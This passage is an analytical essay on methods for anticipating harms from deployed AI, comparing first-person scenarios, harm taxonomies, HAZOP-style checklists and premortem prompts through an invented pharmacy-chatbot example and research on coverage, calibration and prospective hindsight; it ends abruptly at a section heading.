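# Do First-Person Scenario Exercises Help People Foresee the Harms of AI Deployment?

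## What is being compared, and what counts as better

In a scenario exercise, participants look for the harms of an AI system by imagining a specific course of events in which people use it. In a first-person scenario, the participant imagines, writes or acts out those events as someone living through them, such as a patient who follows bad advice. Developers usually go through a checklist, a form or a set of risk categories before release instead. Both approaches serve impact assessment, which *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) defines as the systematic process of identifying a system's potential benefits, risks and mitigations.

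Someone who imagines an AI system harming one particular patient may notice problems that a list of harm categories would never bring to mind. That is a plausible argument for scenarios, but it is nearly as plausible that the same person may come away with a long list of unlikely harms and a strong feeling about the most dramatic one. To test either idea, a researcher has to define the methods being compared and decide what would make one better, and both are harder than they seem.

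### Harms, forms and stories

Deployment harm means damage to people, groups or institutions that results from an AI system in real use. It excludes damage done while a system is being developed. The definition follows *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2022), a taxonomy that ties harm to what people experience once a system is operating. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, uses a broader definition that includes harms from development, such as copyright infringement through training data.

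Perset and Aranda also distinguish an AI incident, in which harm actually occurs, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses count as hazards, and so does each item on a team's pre-launch list if it is plausible. Much of the difficulty in scoring such lists comes from not knowing which hazards will become incidents.

Abstract risk assessment looks for harms using general categories, checklists or forms, without a story about a particular person or event. The Shelby taxonomy could be used for this. It has five categories: representational harms (unjust beliefs about social groups in a system's inputs and outputs), allocative harms (an unfair distribution of resources), quality-of-service harms (a system that works worse for some users), interpersonal harms and harms to the social system. Hospitals often use a form instead. In failure mode and effects analysis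 (FMEA), a team maps a process step by step, lists how each step could fail, and scores each failure for severity, probability and ease of detection.

Scenario exercises are harder to define, because researchers do not agree on what to call them. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich et al., 2025) reviewed 59 computing papers that use scenarios and found the same activity called "speculative design", "what-if scenarios" and "scenario building". It also found five purposes, only one of which is to anticipate threats and risks. Others include gathering people's needs and values and provoking ethical reflection. An exercise that identifies few new harms may therefore still have achieved its organisers' purpose.

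Software tools make the distinction even less clear. According to *RiskLens* (2026), AHA! generates examples of harm for specific stakeholders, ExploreGen generates possible uses and sorts them by the risk classes of the EU's AI Act, and Farsight combines past incident reports with generated use cases, stakeholders and harms that the user can edit. If people find more harms with Farsight, the cause could be the incidents, the stakeholders or simply the prompt to stop and think.

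### Four ingredients and a pharmacy

Scenario exercises usually combine four things that a researcher could, in principle, supply one at a time.

Concrete detail is the easiest part of a scenario to supply. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about an imaginary chatbot, Waso, for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. In one of their 24 scenarios, the respondent is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for nut-free recipes. The situation is specific, though nothing has gone wrong yet. Li and colleagues wrote the failure as a separate part of each scenario, so a respondent can read about the dinner with or without it.

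Asking people to explain a failure they assume has already happened is called prospective hindsight. The prompt can be as simple as "the system failed, why?" and doesn't require characters, so the assumed failure is a separate ingredient of a scenario exercise.

The exercises also differ in viewpoint. In Empathy Mapping, one of the methods Govers and colleagues tried in their workshops, a team picks a stakeholder and fills in what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. The team describes someone else, whereas a first-person scenario puts the participant in the stakeholder's place.

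Writing, acting or simulation adds immersion, because participants have to carry the events forward and find out what comes next. The participants need not be human. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had a language model play the doctor, the patient and the surroundings, then condense the log into a five-sentence story for people to read. The study also tested the method with parts removed. With one model, Gemma, an automated judge preferred the full method's stories to a baseline's 91% of the time. Without the role-play the figure was 85%, and without the simulated course of events it was 73%. These figures compare stories and don't measure harms found, but a test of harm-finding could remove parts in the same way.

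Suppose a pharmacy chain is about to launch a chatbot that answers patients' questions. The chain is invented, but Loblaw, the Canadian retailer that owns Shoppers Drug Mart, launched a similar chatbot in September 2026 and said it handled more than 100,000 questions in its first week, according to *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Patients can link their pharmacy records to it, and with their consent it may also recommend groceries. Outside experts welcomed its use of Canadian clinical sources and told users to read the fine print.

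At Kinney Drugs, a chain in Vermont and New York, an AI assistant handles refills. In Valley News' *Vermont pharmacy AI struggles with medical accuracy* (2026), nearly a dozen customers described wrong dosages, slower processing, and accounts the system could not find. One woman kept getting calls in which she could not make out the name of the drug. She approved the refills anyway and ended up with four bottles of a drug she takes twice a week.

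The invented chain could put the harm-finding task to its staff in four ways:

- By category: "Under each of these five headings, list the harms our chatbot could cause."
- As an open question: "What could go wrong with our chatbot?"
- As a failure already a year old: "A year ago our chatbot failed and we had to withdraw it. Write down what happened."
- As a named patient's day: "You are Denise Pelletier, 74. You take warfarin, a blood thinner, and live forty minutes from our nearest branch. Write your Tuesday, starting when you open the app."

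Neither the category wording nor the open question contains any of the four ingredients. The open question is still useful in an experiment because it shows what people produce without headings. The year-old failure adds one ingredient, the assumed failure. Denise's Tuesday adds concrete detail, a first-person viewpoint and the immersion of writing, but leaves open whether anything goes wrong. If staff find more harms through Denise's Tuesday than through the five headings, the experimenter cannot tell which of at least three changes caused the difference.

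### Six ways to keep score

The simplest measure is the number of harms listed, but it is also the easiest to distort, because dividing one harm into several entries makes the list longer. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops for a London service in which pharmacists look after patients on warfarin. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72 risks. The other used SWIFT, a structured brainstorm built on "what if" questions, and listed 61. But the SWIFT group wrote a single entry for a patient who is unaware of an invitation to the clinic, while the FMEA group wrote two, one for each route the invitation could take. Counts also don't show how widely the answers are spread across types of harm. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, participants who had read no stories put 79.1% of their answers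 under privacy and well-being, while those who had read stories spread theirs more evenly over all 17 types.

Expert ratings of quality deal with some of this. Govers and colleagues, for instance, looked at how plausible and how unusual each impact was. But it is hard to find experts and get them to agree. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) asked 56 hospital staff to review two FMEAs on the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, and only three replied. One had no comments on the failures themselves, one was satisfied, and one thought the teams had missed important failures and got some of the priorities wrong.

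Coverage is the share of harms that a method listed, out of those that occurred or that an expert panel accepts. Shebl and colleagues compared the same FMEAs with 22 incidents that staff had reported over the preceding three years. The teams had anticipated the type of 13 of them, or 59%. Seven of the nine they missed involved omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often. The 59% is unimpressive because these incidents were already on file when the teams met. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a British lung-radiotherapy department's local FMEA anticipated 25 of 38 incidents, or 66%.

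These percentages depend on a total that nobody really knows, because staff do not report everything. *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* cites a review of hospital records that found adverse events in about 23.6% of admissions, far more than voluntary reporting usually picks up. Potts and colleagues had no definitive list of risks either, so they estimated the total with a technique biologists use to count animals. If the FMEA group found 37% of the risks on the SWIFT list, it probably found about 37% of all the risks. The FMEA group found 72 risks, which implies a total near 190 and coverage of 38% for FMEA and 32% for SWIFT. The estimate assumes that a risk found by one method is no more likely to be found by the other. Obvious risks break that assumption, which would make the true total higher and both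 coverage figures lower.

Another measure is the share of listed harms that occur, but people who write scenarios may object to it. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) describes scenario writing as aiming for plausibility and explicitly not for prediction. The measure also has a practical problem. If the scenario about Denise's Tuesday prompts the chain to add a warning about aspirin, and nobody on warfarin then takes aspirin on the chatbot's advice, the harm never occurs and the scorer marks it as a false alarm. The measure is therefore fair only for harms that nobody tried to prevent.

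Calibration is how closely the probabilities people attach to the items on a list match how often those events happen. The FMEA teams in Shebl's study expected most of the failures they listed to recur at least monthly, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams seem to have overestimated the frequency, although under-reporting makes it hard to say by how much.

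The chain is meant to end in changes to the product. Usability researchers, who have long compared methods of finding faults in software, treat this as a separate criterion. Anders Bruun's thesis on usability evaluation lists it as "downstream utility", alongside thoroughness, validity, reliability and cost effectiveness. Even a long list of harms has no downstream utility if it leads to no changes. Thoroughness corresponds roughly to coverage, and validity to the share of reported problems that prove real.

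### Gaining on one measure and losing on another

Adding a harm to a list can never lower the list's coverage, but if that harm doesn't occur, the extra entry lowers the share of predictions that come true. Any method that gets people to write more will therefore tend to look better on coverage and worse on false alarms, whether or not it improves their foresight.

Scope does the same, less obviously. Both warfarin workshops worked from a diagram of the steps under the clinic's own control. Earlier investigations had indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, but these risks hardly appeared on either workshop's list. The FMEA group raised the question of whether patients understood their treatment, but set it aside because it did not fit the structure of the exercise. A scenario that followed a patient through her day would not have had that boundary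 and might well have caught both problems. But Denise would never see the software fault that drops her name from a clinic's list, and someone writing about her day could easily miss it.

The following case and its numbers are invented. One team at the pharmacy chain fills in the category form, and another writes accounts of patients' days. The chain changes nothing in response, and ten harms occur over the next year.

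| | Category form | Patient's day |
|---|---|---|
| Harms listed | 12 | 18 |
| Listed harms that occurred | 5 | 6 |
| Coverage of the ten | 50% | 60% |
| Share borne out | 42% | 33% |
| False alarms | 7 | 12 |

The scenario team did better on number and coverage, and the form team did better on false alarms and the share of entries that proved correct. The scenario team listed six more entries, with one more real harm and five more false alarms. The longer list isn't worthwhile if looking into each entry takes more than a sixth of the effort that catching an ordinary harm would justify.

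Either team could be better calibrated. If both teams had given every entry a 50% chance, the form team would have expected six harms and seen five, while the scenario team would have expected nine and seen six. But the scenario team could have fixed its calibration by giving every entry a 33% chance instead, without changing its list.

So far every harm has counted the same. Now suppose that nine of the ten are nuisances that count for one unit each. In the tenth, a patient on warfarin follows the chatbot's advice, takes a double dose and dies of a bleed, and this counts for 50 units, which makes the total 59. If only the scenario team listed the death, that team foresaw 55 units (93%) and the form team 5 (8%), and the longer list is worth almost any extra effort. If only the form team listed it, the form team foresaw 92% and the scenario team 10%, although every figure in the table stays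 the same.

The figure of 50 is arbitrary, and a death may deserve a much larger number. That would make the result even more lopsided, and the result would also depend on a single entry. With one such event in a year, the score depends largely on chance, so a fair comparison would need many products, or many teams assessing the same one.

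## What checklists and risk categories find and miss

The pharmacy chain's staff could assess its chatbot without stories by working through a harm taxonomy, filling in an impact-assessment form or running a hazard analysis. These methods start from headings or from the steps of a process, and they tend to bring up different problems.

With a taxonomy, the team takes one heading at a time and looks for ways the chatbot could cause that type of harm. Under Shelby's representational harms, someone might write that the chatbot treats a patient who asks about methadone as an addict. Under allocative harms, the team might list longer queues for patients without smartphones, and under quality of service, worse answers in Spanish than in English. Interpersonal harms would include a husband reading about his wife's contraceptives through a login they share. The last heading, harms to the social system,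 takes more effort because the team has to think about what happens when a whole region gets used to asking a chatbot instead of a pharmacist.

A team filling out an impact-assessment form starts by describing the chatbot's purpose, its data, its intended users and the uses the chain will not allow. Then the team lists everyone the chatbot could affect, including people who never open it, such as the pharmacists who will handle the complaints. For each group, the team records benefits and harms, rates each harm's severity and likelihood, and names a mitigation and someone responsible for it.

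A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, goes into more detail. The team divides a process into steps, states what each step should do, and combines each step with a fixed list of guidewords such as "no", "more" and "late". Each combination describes a deviation, and the team looks for its causes, its consequences and any existing safeguards. One step in the chatbot's work is to read a patient's current warfarin dose from the pharmacy record and tell the patient. Five guidewords could produce these entries:

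| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | The patient gets no dose | The record lookup fails |
| More | The dose is too high | The chatbot adds an old prescription to the new one |
| Other than | The patient gets someone else's dose | Two patients share a name and birthday |
| Late | The patient gets last month's dose | The clinic's change has not reached the record |
| As well as | The dose is right, but an offer for a herbal remedy that interferes with warfarin comes with it | The shop's recommendations ignore prescriptions |

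The best argument for this method is that nobody has to picture the harm first. Few people would write a story about two patients with the same name and birthday, but the guide word "other than" leads to them almost mechanically. Applying "no" to the step that copies the names would also lead the team to a software fault that Denise would never see, one that drops her from a clinic's list.

Forms also help identify harms to people who don't use the system. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed someone other than the system's end user. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, describe a high school near Baltimore where an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun and armed police handcuffed the student. They call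 the model's error ordinary and blame the severity on the surrounding procedure, in which nobody confirmed the alarm before the police responded. A story about the system's operator could easily have left that student out, but a form with a row for bystanders would at least have prompted someone to ask how the system might harm them.

A checklist's breadth depends on which harms it lists, though. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving children and found that general taxonomies did not adequately cover several of the harms, including sexualization, compulsive use and dependency on a chatbot. They had to add these as new types.

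Repeatability is a weaker advantage than it looks, because the chain may get different answers even if it gives its staff the same headings every year. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three hazard-analysis methods to a coding agent inside an AI company, and they expect that different analysts with the same sources would produce different sets of hazards. They think such methods make the analysts' judgements open to audit without removing them. People can also disagree when sorting incidents that have already happened. When two of Jiao's coders independently classified a sample of 150, their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for types of failure. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions.

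Carlucci and colleagues decided against HAZOP because it depends on well-defined steps with a clear intended function and does not deal with adversaries. They were studying loss of control over AI agents, but their objection also applies to part of the pharmacy's problem. Unlike a refill, an open conversation mostly lacks well-defined steps, and no guideword in the table leads naturally to a fraudster who copies the chatbot to collect patients' insurance numbers.

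### Developers, researchers and recorded incidents

Fraud is also where the experts' lists differ from the record of real harms. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers and researchers list with harms that reached the news. The developers' risks came from model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and limits, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The researchers' risks came from the MIT Risk Repository, which holds 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. The real harms came from the AI Incident Database, which contained 869 incidents in January 2025. GPT-4o, a language model, sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories. The table merges two of these categories, and the researchers' figure in that row is what remains after subtracting the other five.

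| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, or system failures and limitations | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers focus on what they can observe while testing a model, such as bias and errors. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of the incidents. In one, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The closest developers came to describing this risk was with entries such as "outputs realistic faces", which Rao and colleagues consider too vague to help prevent harm. They suggest that both groups neglect malicious use because it depends on human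 behaviour that is hard to predict.

These percentages measure how much attention each kind of harm gets, not whether it gets mentioned at all. The developers' 4% still amounts to about 1,500 mentions of malicious use, and a single specific mention would be enough to put a harm on a list. The developers' figures also include exact duplicates, which made up 96% of the risk sections, so a paragraph that hundreds of people pasted into their cards counts hundreds of times. And someone who uploads a general-purpose model often doesn't know what others will do with it, whereas the pharmacy chain knows what its chatbot is for.

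Part of the smaller gap, between 17% and 22%, may come from labelling, because people labelled the researchers' risks and GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time, and its most common disagreement was to put a risk under malicious use when people had put it elsewhere. The eighteen-point gap between developers and incidents is harder to explain this way, since GPT-4o labelled both.

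The model cards also show that forms fail in practice because people leave them blank. Only 14% of the 461,181 cards had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those 64,116 sections contained only the default template. A company that requires a signature on its assessment should get more complete forms than a website that relies on volunteers.

Rao and colleagues recommend that developers use taxonomies as "cheatsheets". Their data can't show whether this works, because they did not compare developers who had a taxonomy with developers who had none. The Farsight study, an experiment on finding AI harms, is more relevant because its baseline was a checklist-style guide.

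### News as a yardstick

Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18% of the researchers' list but only 4% of incidents in the database. Either researchers worry too much about these harms or the database misses them. Rao and colleagues favour the second explanation. They call the researchers' attention forward-looking because such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace.

The AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, both treat an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues point out that harms building up over months or years will rarely appear in such collections. If patients' reliance on the chatbot gradually led the chain to close its rural branches, there might never be a day on which a reporter could write that the chatbot had caused the closures.

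That doesn't show that the researchers' 18% is right. It only means that a low count in the database is weak evidence against them.

News coverage also favours sudden events. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a count of deaths reported over a year in two American newspapers, one on each coast. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. They also ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. When students and members of a civic organisation estimated how many people die of each cause, their errors resembled the newspapers'. With the true frequencies held constant, their estimates correlated with the deaths reported at 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and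 colleagues caution that the influence could run either way, because editors may print what readers already think important.

This complicates testing scenario exercises against news-based data. People who imagine dramatic events will probably imagine the kind that reporters write about, so their lists could match the database well because both lean towards drama. Someone who predicted that a form would lead to hundreds of small dosing errors would get little credit.

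Some recorded harms are also partly assumed. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had suffered harm, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues coded the worst case. For example, when a user put down a dog after a conversation with a chatbot, they treated the decision as a mistake. The choice of database matters too, because a method could score well against one collection and badly against another. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues left out the OECD's incident monitor because it collects reports automatically and defines incidents more broadly, while Jiao and colleagues took 1,143 of their 1,331 cases from it.

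The cases are therefore more useful to the pharmacy chain than the percentages. About 190 incidents of malicious use are enough to justify giving it a heading on the form, whatever its true share of all harm.

### Missing branches

Evidence from an older kind of list, the fault tree, suggests that people filling in a form often won't notice when such a heading is missing. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

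The 93 students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other". Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches and put 14% there, but they would have put 46.8% if they had allowed for what was missing. Another 26 saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches and put 22.7% under "other", when the right figure was 61.1%.

Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience also put too little under "other", 21.5% instead of 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call them "almost as insensitive" as lay people, which seems a little harsh, because they moved about 41% of the missing failures into "other", while the first group of students, who saw the same shortened tree, moved 16%. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so the difference between mechanics and students could be partly luck. But it agrees with a later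 experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, which found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

Dubé-Rioux and Russo, in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988), attributed the error to availability, or judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A branch labelled "other" brings very few examples to mind compared with a named one. The 1978 experiments also showed that people rated a branch as more important when it was split into two, which matters for judgements of probability.

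In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree judged starting failures of every kind less likely than people who saw the full one. A short harm form could likewise leave the pharmacy team thinking the chatbot is safer than it is. But the fault-tree participants divided up failures of a familiar machine and did not have to come up with any of their own. The experiments are good evidence that an "other" box will not alert people to what a list leaves out, but weaker evidence that people with a short form would find fewer harms.

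A missing category can also lead people to misclassify risks. Rao and colleagues first tried an older taxonomy from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which has no heading for system failures. Risks that didn't fit ended up under representation and toxicity, whose share rose from 44% to more than 62%. Readers of that total would think developers cared mostly about bias.

### Whether the list itself helps

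A checklist may work mainly by reminding people to look for problems. In an online experiment with 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, asking code reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the checklist matched the code under review. Scenarios could work the same way. An experiment that compares a story only with no prompt can't separate the story's effect from that of a simple reminder, which is a good reason to include a group asked only "What could go wrong?"

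A longer list may not change what people do, either. *The Role of Perceived Control, Attention-Shaping, and Expertise* (Du, Keil and colleagues, 2006) reports a role-playing experiment with 102 practitioners and 105 students on how people assess IT project risks with and without a tool that directs their attention. *The influence of checklists and roles on software practitioner risk perception* (Keil, Li and colleagues, 2008) examines checklists together with the practitioner's role. In this line of research, checklists helped managers identify more risks, but the number they identified did not correlate significantly with their decisions. One possible reason is that a few risks largely determine the decision. If so, the pharmacy chain would gain little from listing 40 harms instead of 20 unless the added harms included one that would make it delay the launch.

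### Estimating what nobody has found

The chain would still like to know how many failures its list leaves out. The warfarin workshops offered one way to estimate this, from the overlap between two lists. Another way uses the number of failures that turn up only once.

Suppose the chain tests its chatbot with 2,000 realistic conversations and finds 60 kinds of failure, 30 of which appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation shows a new kind of failure is 30 in 2,000, or 1.5%. The estimate comes from treating each conversation in turn as the next one and checking whether it showed a kind of failure that the other 1,999 did not. If no conversation contained more than one failure, this is true of exactly 30 conversations.

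A related formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. It squares the number of kinds seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice, which gives 900 ÷ 20, or at least 45. Each of these is rare, but in a week with 100,000 conversations, about 1,500 would show a failure that never appeared in testing.

A team that checks the Good–Turing estimate after every conversation, and stops testing as soon as it is low enough, has many chances to stop when the estimate is low only by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that stays valid however often the team checks.

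The method works like a bet. Suppose the chain wants to show that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that it is. In a simple version, the gambler's money grows by 5% after every conversation without a new kind of failure and shrinks by 45% after every conversation with one. If the true chance is 10% or more, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. So if the gambler does reach $20, the chain can stop testing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%. That takes 62 conversations in a row with nothing new, and each new kind of failure adds about 13 to the total. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so the gambler recovers sooner from the many failures discovered at the beginning.

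Li, Hays and colleagues tried it on records of real sessions with AI coding agents and distinguished 538 kinds of failure. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to get below 10%. A variant that left most of the labelling to a cheaper, less reliable labeller needed only 896 trusted labels but 8,943 sessions in total. A threshold of 10% would be far too loose for a pharmacy, and a stricter one would take more sessions.

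The method suits test conversations better than lists of harms. It requires sessions that resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, and a brainstormed list isn't a sample. People usually write each harm down once, so almost every harm on a list would look rare. The method also needs a rule for deciding when two failures are the same kind, which raises again the problem of splitting one harm into several entries. It doesn't account for severity, so a fatal double dose and a misspelt drug name each count as one new kind. It also counts only what the tester can see in the session. If the chatbot gives Denise the right dose and she misreads it, the transcript won't show the error.

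The chain could adapt the idea by treating its staff as the sample. If 20 people fill in the form separately and 24 harms each appear on only one form, the next person would probably add about one new harm (24 ÷ 20). That would be a sensible way to decide when to stop asking colleagues, but it only estimates what else similar people would think of, which may be much less than what could go wrong. If everyone on the staff overlooks fraud, the estimate can still fall to zero.

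## Explaining a failure as if it had already happened

If nobody on the pharmacy chain's staff thinks of fraud, asking more colleagues the same question won't help, but asking a different question might. One of the smallest changes the chain could make is to use the prompt about the year-old failure, which relies on prospective hindsight. The prompt gives the staff no new information, so any benefit has to come from how they search what they already know.

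### What prospective hindsight is not

A forecaster starts from today and judges what will follow. Someone at the chain might estimate a one in ten chance that it will withdraw the chatbot within a year. In prospective hindsight, people assume the withdrawal has happened and explain why, so their answers don't measure how likely it is. However, imagining an outcome can raise the probability people give it.

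Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how well they would have predicted it. It requires an outcome that they believe really happened. *Hindsight bias* (2012), a review article, describes an inability to recapture the uncertainty that people felt before the event. Prospective hindsight is a technique that deliberately encourages a similar state of mind. The resemblance is a little worrying because the review also warns that knowing an outcome can narrow people's attention to a single cause, and someone looking for harms wants to consider many.

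Counterfactual thinking starts from something that did happen and changes part of it. *Prototypical prospection* (Kane, Van Boven and McGraw, 2012) recounts a well-known example in which two travellers reach the airport half an hour late. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone (96%) expected the second man to be more upset, because he can easily imagine having caught his plane. People who imagine a different past tend to stay close to the facts. After a real overdose, a pharmacist might think "if only the clinic had phoned", but staff explaining an invented failure have no such facts to stay close to.

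### Thirty per cent more of what?

The experiments that people cite for prospective hindsight come from *Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. The paper became famous through Klein's two-page magazine article *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), which introduced the premortem, a group procedure based on prospective hindsight. According to Klein, the researchers found that prospective hindsight raises "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%.

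In *The premortem*, Collins describes the result differently. People who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Collins also points out that their paper is the only research Klein cites.

Klein's version is hard to defend even without the original paper, because an imagined event has no true causes to check the answers against. Counting correct reasons, unlike simply counting reasons, would require real events with known causes or a panel of experts to judge the answers.

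The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to use the method. Suppose a colleague who answers the ordinary question gives ten reasons, four of them sound. A 30% gain would bring the total to thirteen. If the extra reasons are as good as the others, about five of the thirteen are sound, and Klein's claim is correct. If none of the extra reasons is sound, the number of sound reasons stays at four and their share falls from 40% to 31%. Klein's claim therefore depends on the extra reasons being as good as the rest, which the researchers did not measure.

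The stronger claim is also not always attributed to Klein. The Handbook Co.'s *How to stress test a big decision* lists the 1989 paper among its sources, with volume and page numbers, and attaches Klein's phrase about correctly identifying reasons. A reader would probably assume that the phrase came from the experiment.

Even the count of reasons could be inflated. People explaining a settled event may write in more detail, and detail can turn one reason into two, much as the FMEA group in the warfarin workshops counted one missed invitation as two risks. If the gain holds up, it is a respectable result for rewording a question, but it isn't evidence of better foresight.

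### Certainty or tense

The comparison that Collins describes changes two things at once. "It has happened" differs from "it may happen" in tense and also in certainty. To find out which matters, a researcher could cross them. At the pharmacy chain, the four versions would be:

| | Uncertain | Certain |
|---|---|---|
| Future | "Our chatbot may fail next year. Why might it?" | "Our chatbot will fail next year. Why will it?" |
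| Past | "Our chatbot may have failed last year. Why might it have?" | "Our chatbot failed last year. Why did it?" |

If certainty produces the effect, both prompts in the right-hand column should yield longer lists, and if tense produces it, both prompts in the bottom row should. The 30% figure compares the top left with the bottom right, so on its own it fits either explanation or a mixture of the two. The difference matters in practice because, if certainty is enough, the chain can tell its staff to treat the failure as certain without asking them to imagine that it has already happened.

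Tense seems to affect the kind of cause that people look for. In *Temporal Perspective and Attributions*, a study of how people explain success and failure, participants imagined themselves or someone else succeeding or failing in the past, the present or the future. The researchers concluded that the time frame changes how stable the named causes are, meaning whether people attribute the outcome to something lasting or something passing. Research on tense and intention has also found that people see the same behaviour as more intentional when it lies in the future than when it lies in the past. In one study from this research, Burns, Caruso and Bartels had 472 people imagine playing a game for money with a stranger who chose one of three dice, one selfish, one fair and one generous.

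If that carries over to harm-finding, staff given the past-tense prompt may think of accidents more readily than of people who mean harm. Developers' lists already neglect malicious use, and the prompt could make them neglect it more. This is speculative, since judging a stranger's choice of dice is quite different from explaining a chatbot's failure, but it is a reason to test the future-certain prompt as well.

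Certainty alone may not be enough either. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a security breach, under which everyone had five days to change their email password. Some students imagined that the plan had failed catastrophically, some imagined that it had succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Although both imagined outcomes were equally certain, only the students who imagined failure lost significantly more confidence in the plan than the control group. The groups were small, and the study measured confidence rather than the number of reasons, but the result suggests that certainty about an outcome makes people more critical only when the outcome is bad.

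### From a settled failure to its causes

If prospective hindsight does produce more reasons, the most likely explanation is that people who treat an event as settled can put their effort into explaining it, rather than spending some of it on whether the event will happen. An explanation also needs particular causes, such as a clinic changing a patient's dose on Friday and the pharmacy record not being updated until Monday, while a prediction can rest on something as general as "the data might be poor". Looking for particular causes probably brings more of them to mind.

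Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) supports the idea that a settled outcome changes how people think. When Fischhoff told people how an event had turned out, they rated that outcome as more likely and changed their minds about which facts had been relevant. This happened even when the reported outcome was false, so merely being told that something happened can change what people notice. But Fischhoff's participants had reason to believe the report, while the pharmacy's staff know that the chain invented the report they were given.

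Imagining that a failure has already happened differs from remembering one, which could weaken the exercise's effect. According to *Time in mind*, a review of research on how people perceive and remember time, remembering usually begins with a jump to a known moment, while imagining the future unfolds gradually from the present, with several possible courses competing. Past events also feel more certain because people have a sense of having been there. Prospective hindsight starts people at the failure, so it can copy the jump but not the sense of having been there.

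Research on stereotyped futures gives some support to the claim that looking back produces more specific causes. Kane and colleagues asked 56 students to imagine three encounters with homeless people, either in the past year or in the coming one. On a seven-point scale, students who imagined the future rated the three people as more alike (4.38 against 3.64) and closer to the "average" homeless person (4.65 against 3.97). A second experiment, in which 73 people described three occasions of ordering pizza, found the same pattern. In a third, people chose more abstract descriptions of actions when they thought about the future, however far away it was.

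These participants rated their own imaginings, so their ratings might only reflect a belief that the future is more typical. To address this, one group in the fourth experiment drew past or future tropical holidays, and other people judged the drawings without knowing which were which. They judged the drawings of future holidays to be more typical.

Less stereotyped accounts would be useful, because a team that imagines a typical chatbot failure will miss the untypical ones. But the past-tense prompt may not produce such accounts, given how Kane and colleagues explain the finding. They think people imagine the past in a less stereotyped way because real events constrain it. Someone who has ordered pizza, for example, remembers the night the driver got lost. The pharmacy chain's staff have no memories of next year's withdrawal to draw on, so they may fall back on a typical disaster even when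 they write in the past tense.

The team could borrow details from real incidents. Someone who had read about the Kinney Drugs customer with four bottles of the same drug would have at least one odd, real event to build on. But the incident would then partly explain why the team foresaw extra harms.

### Working backwards

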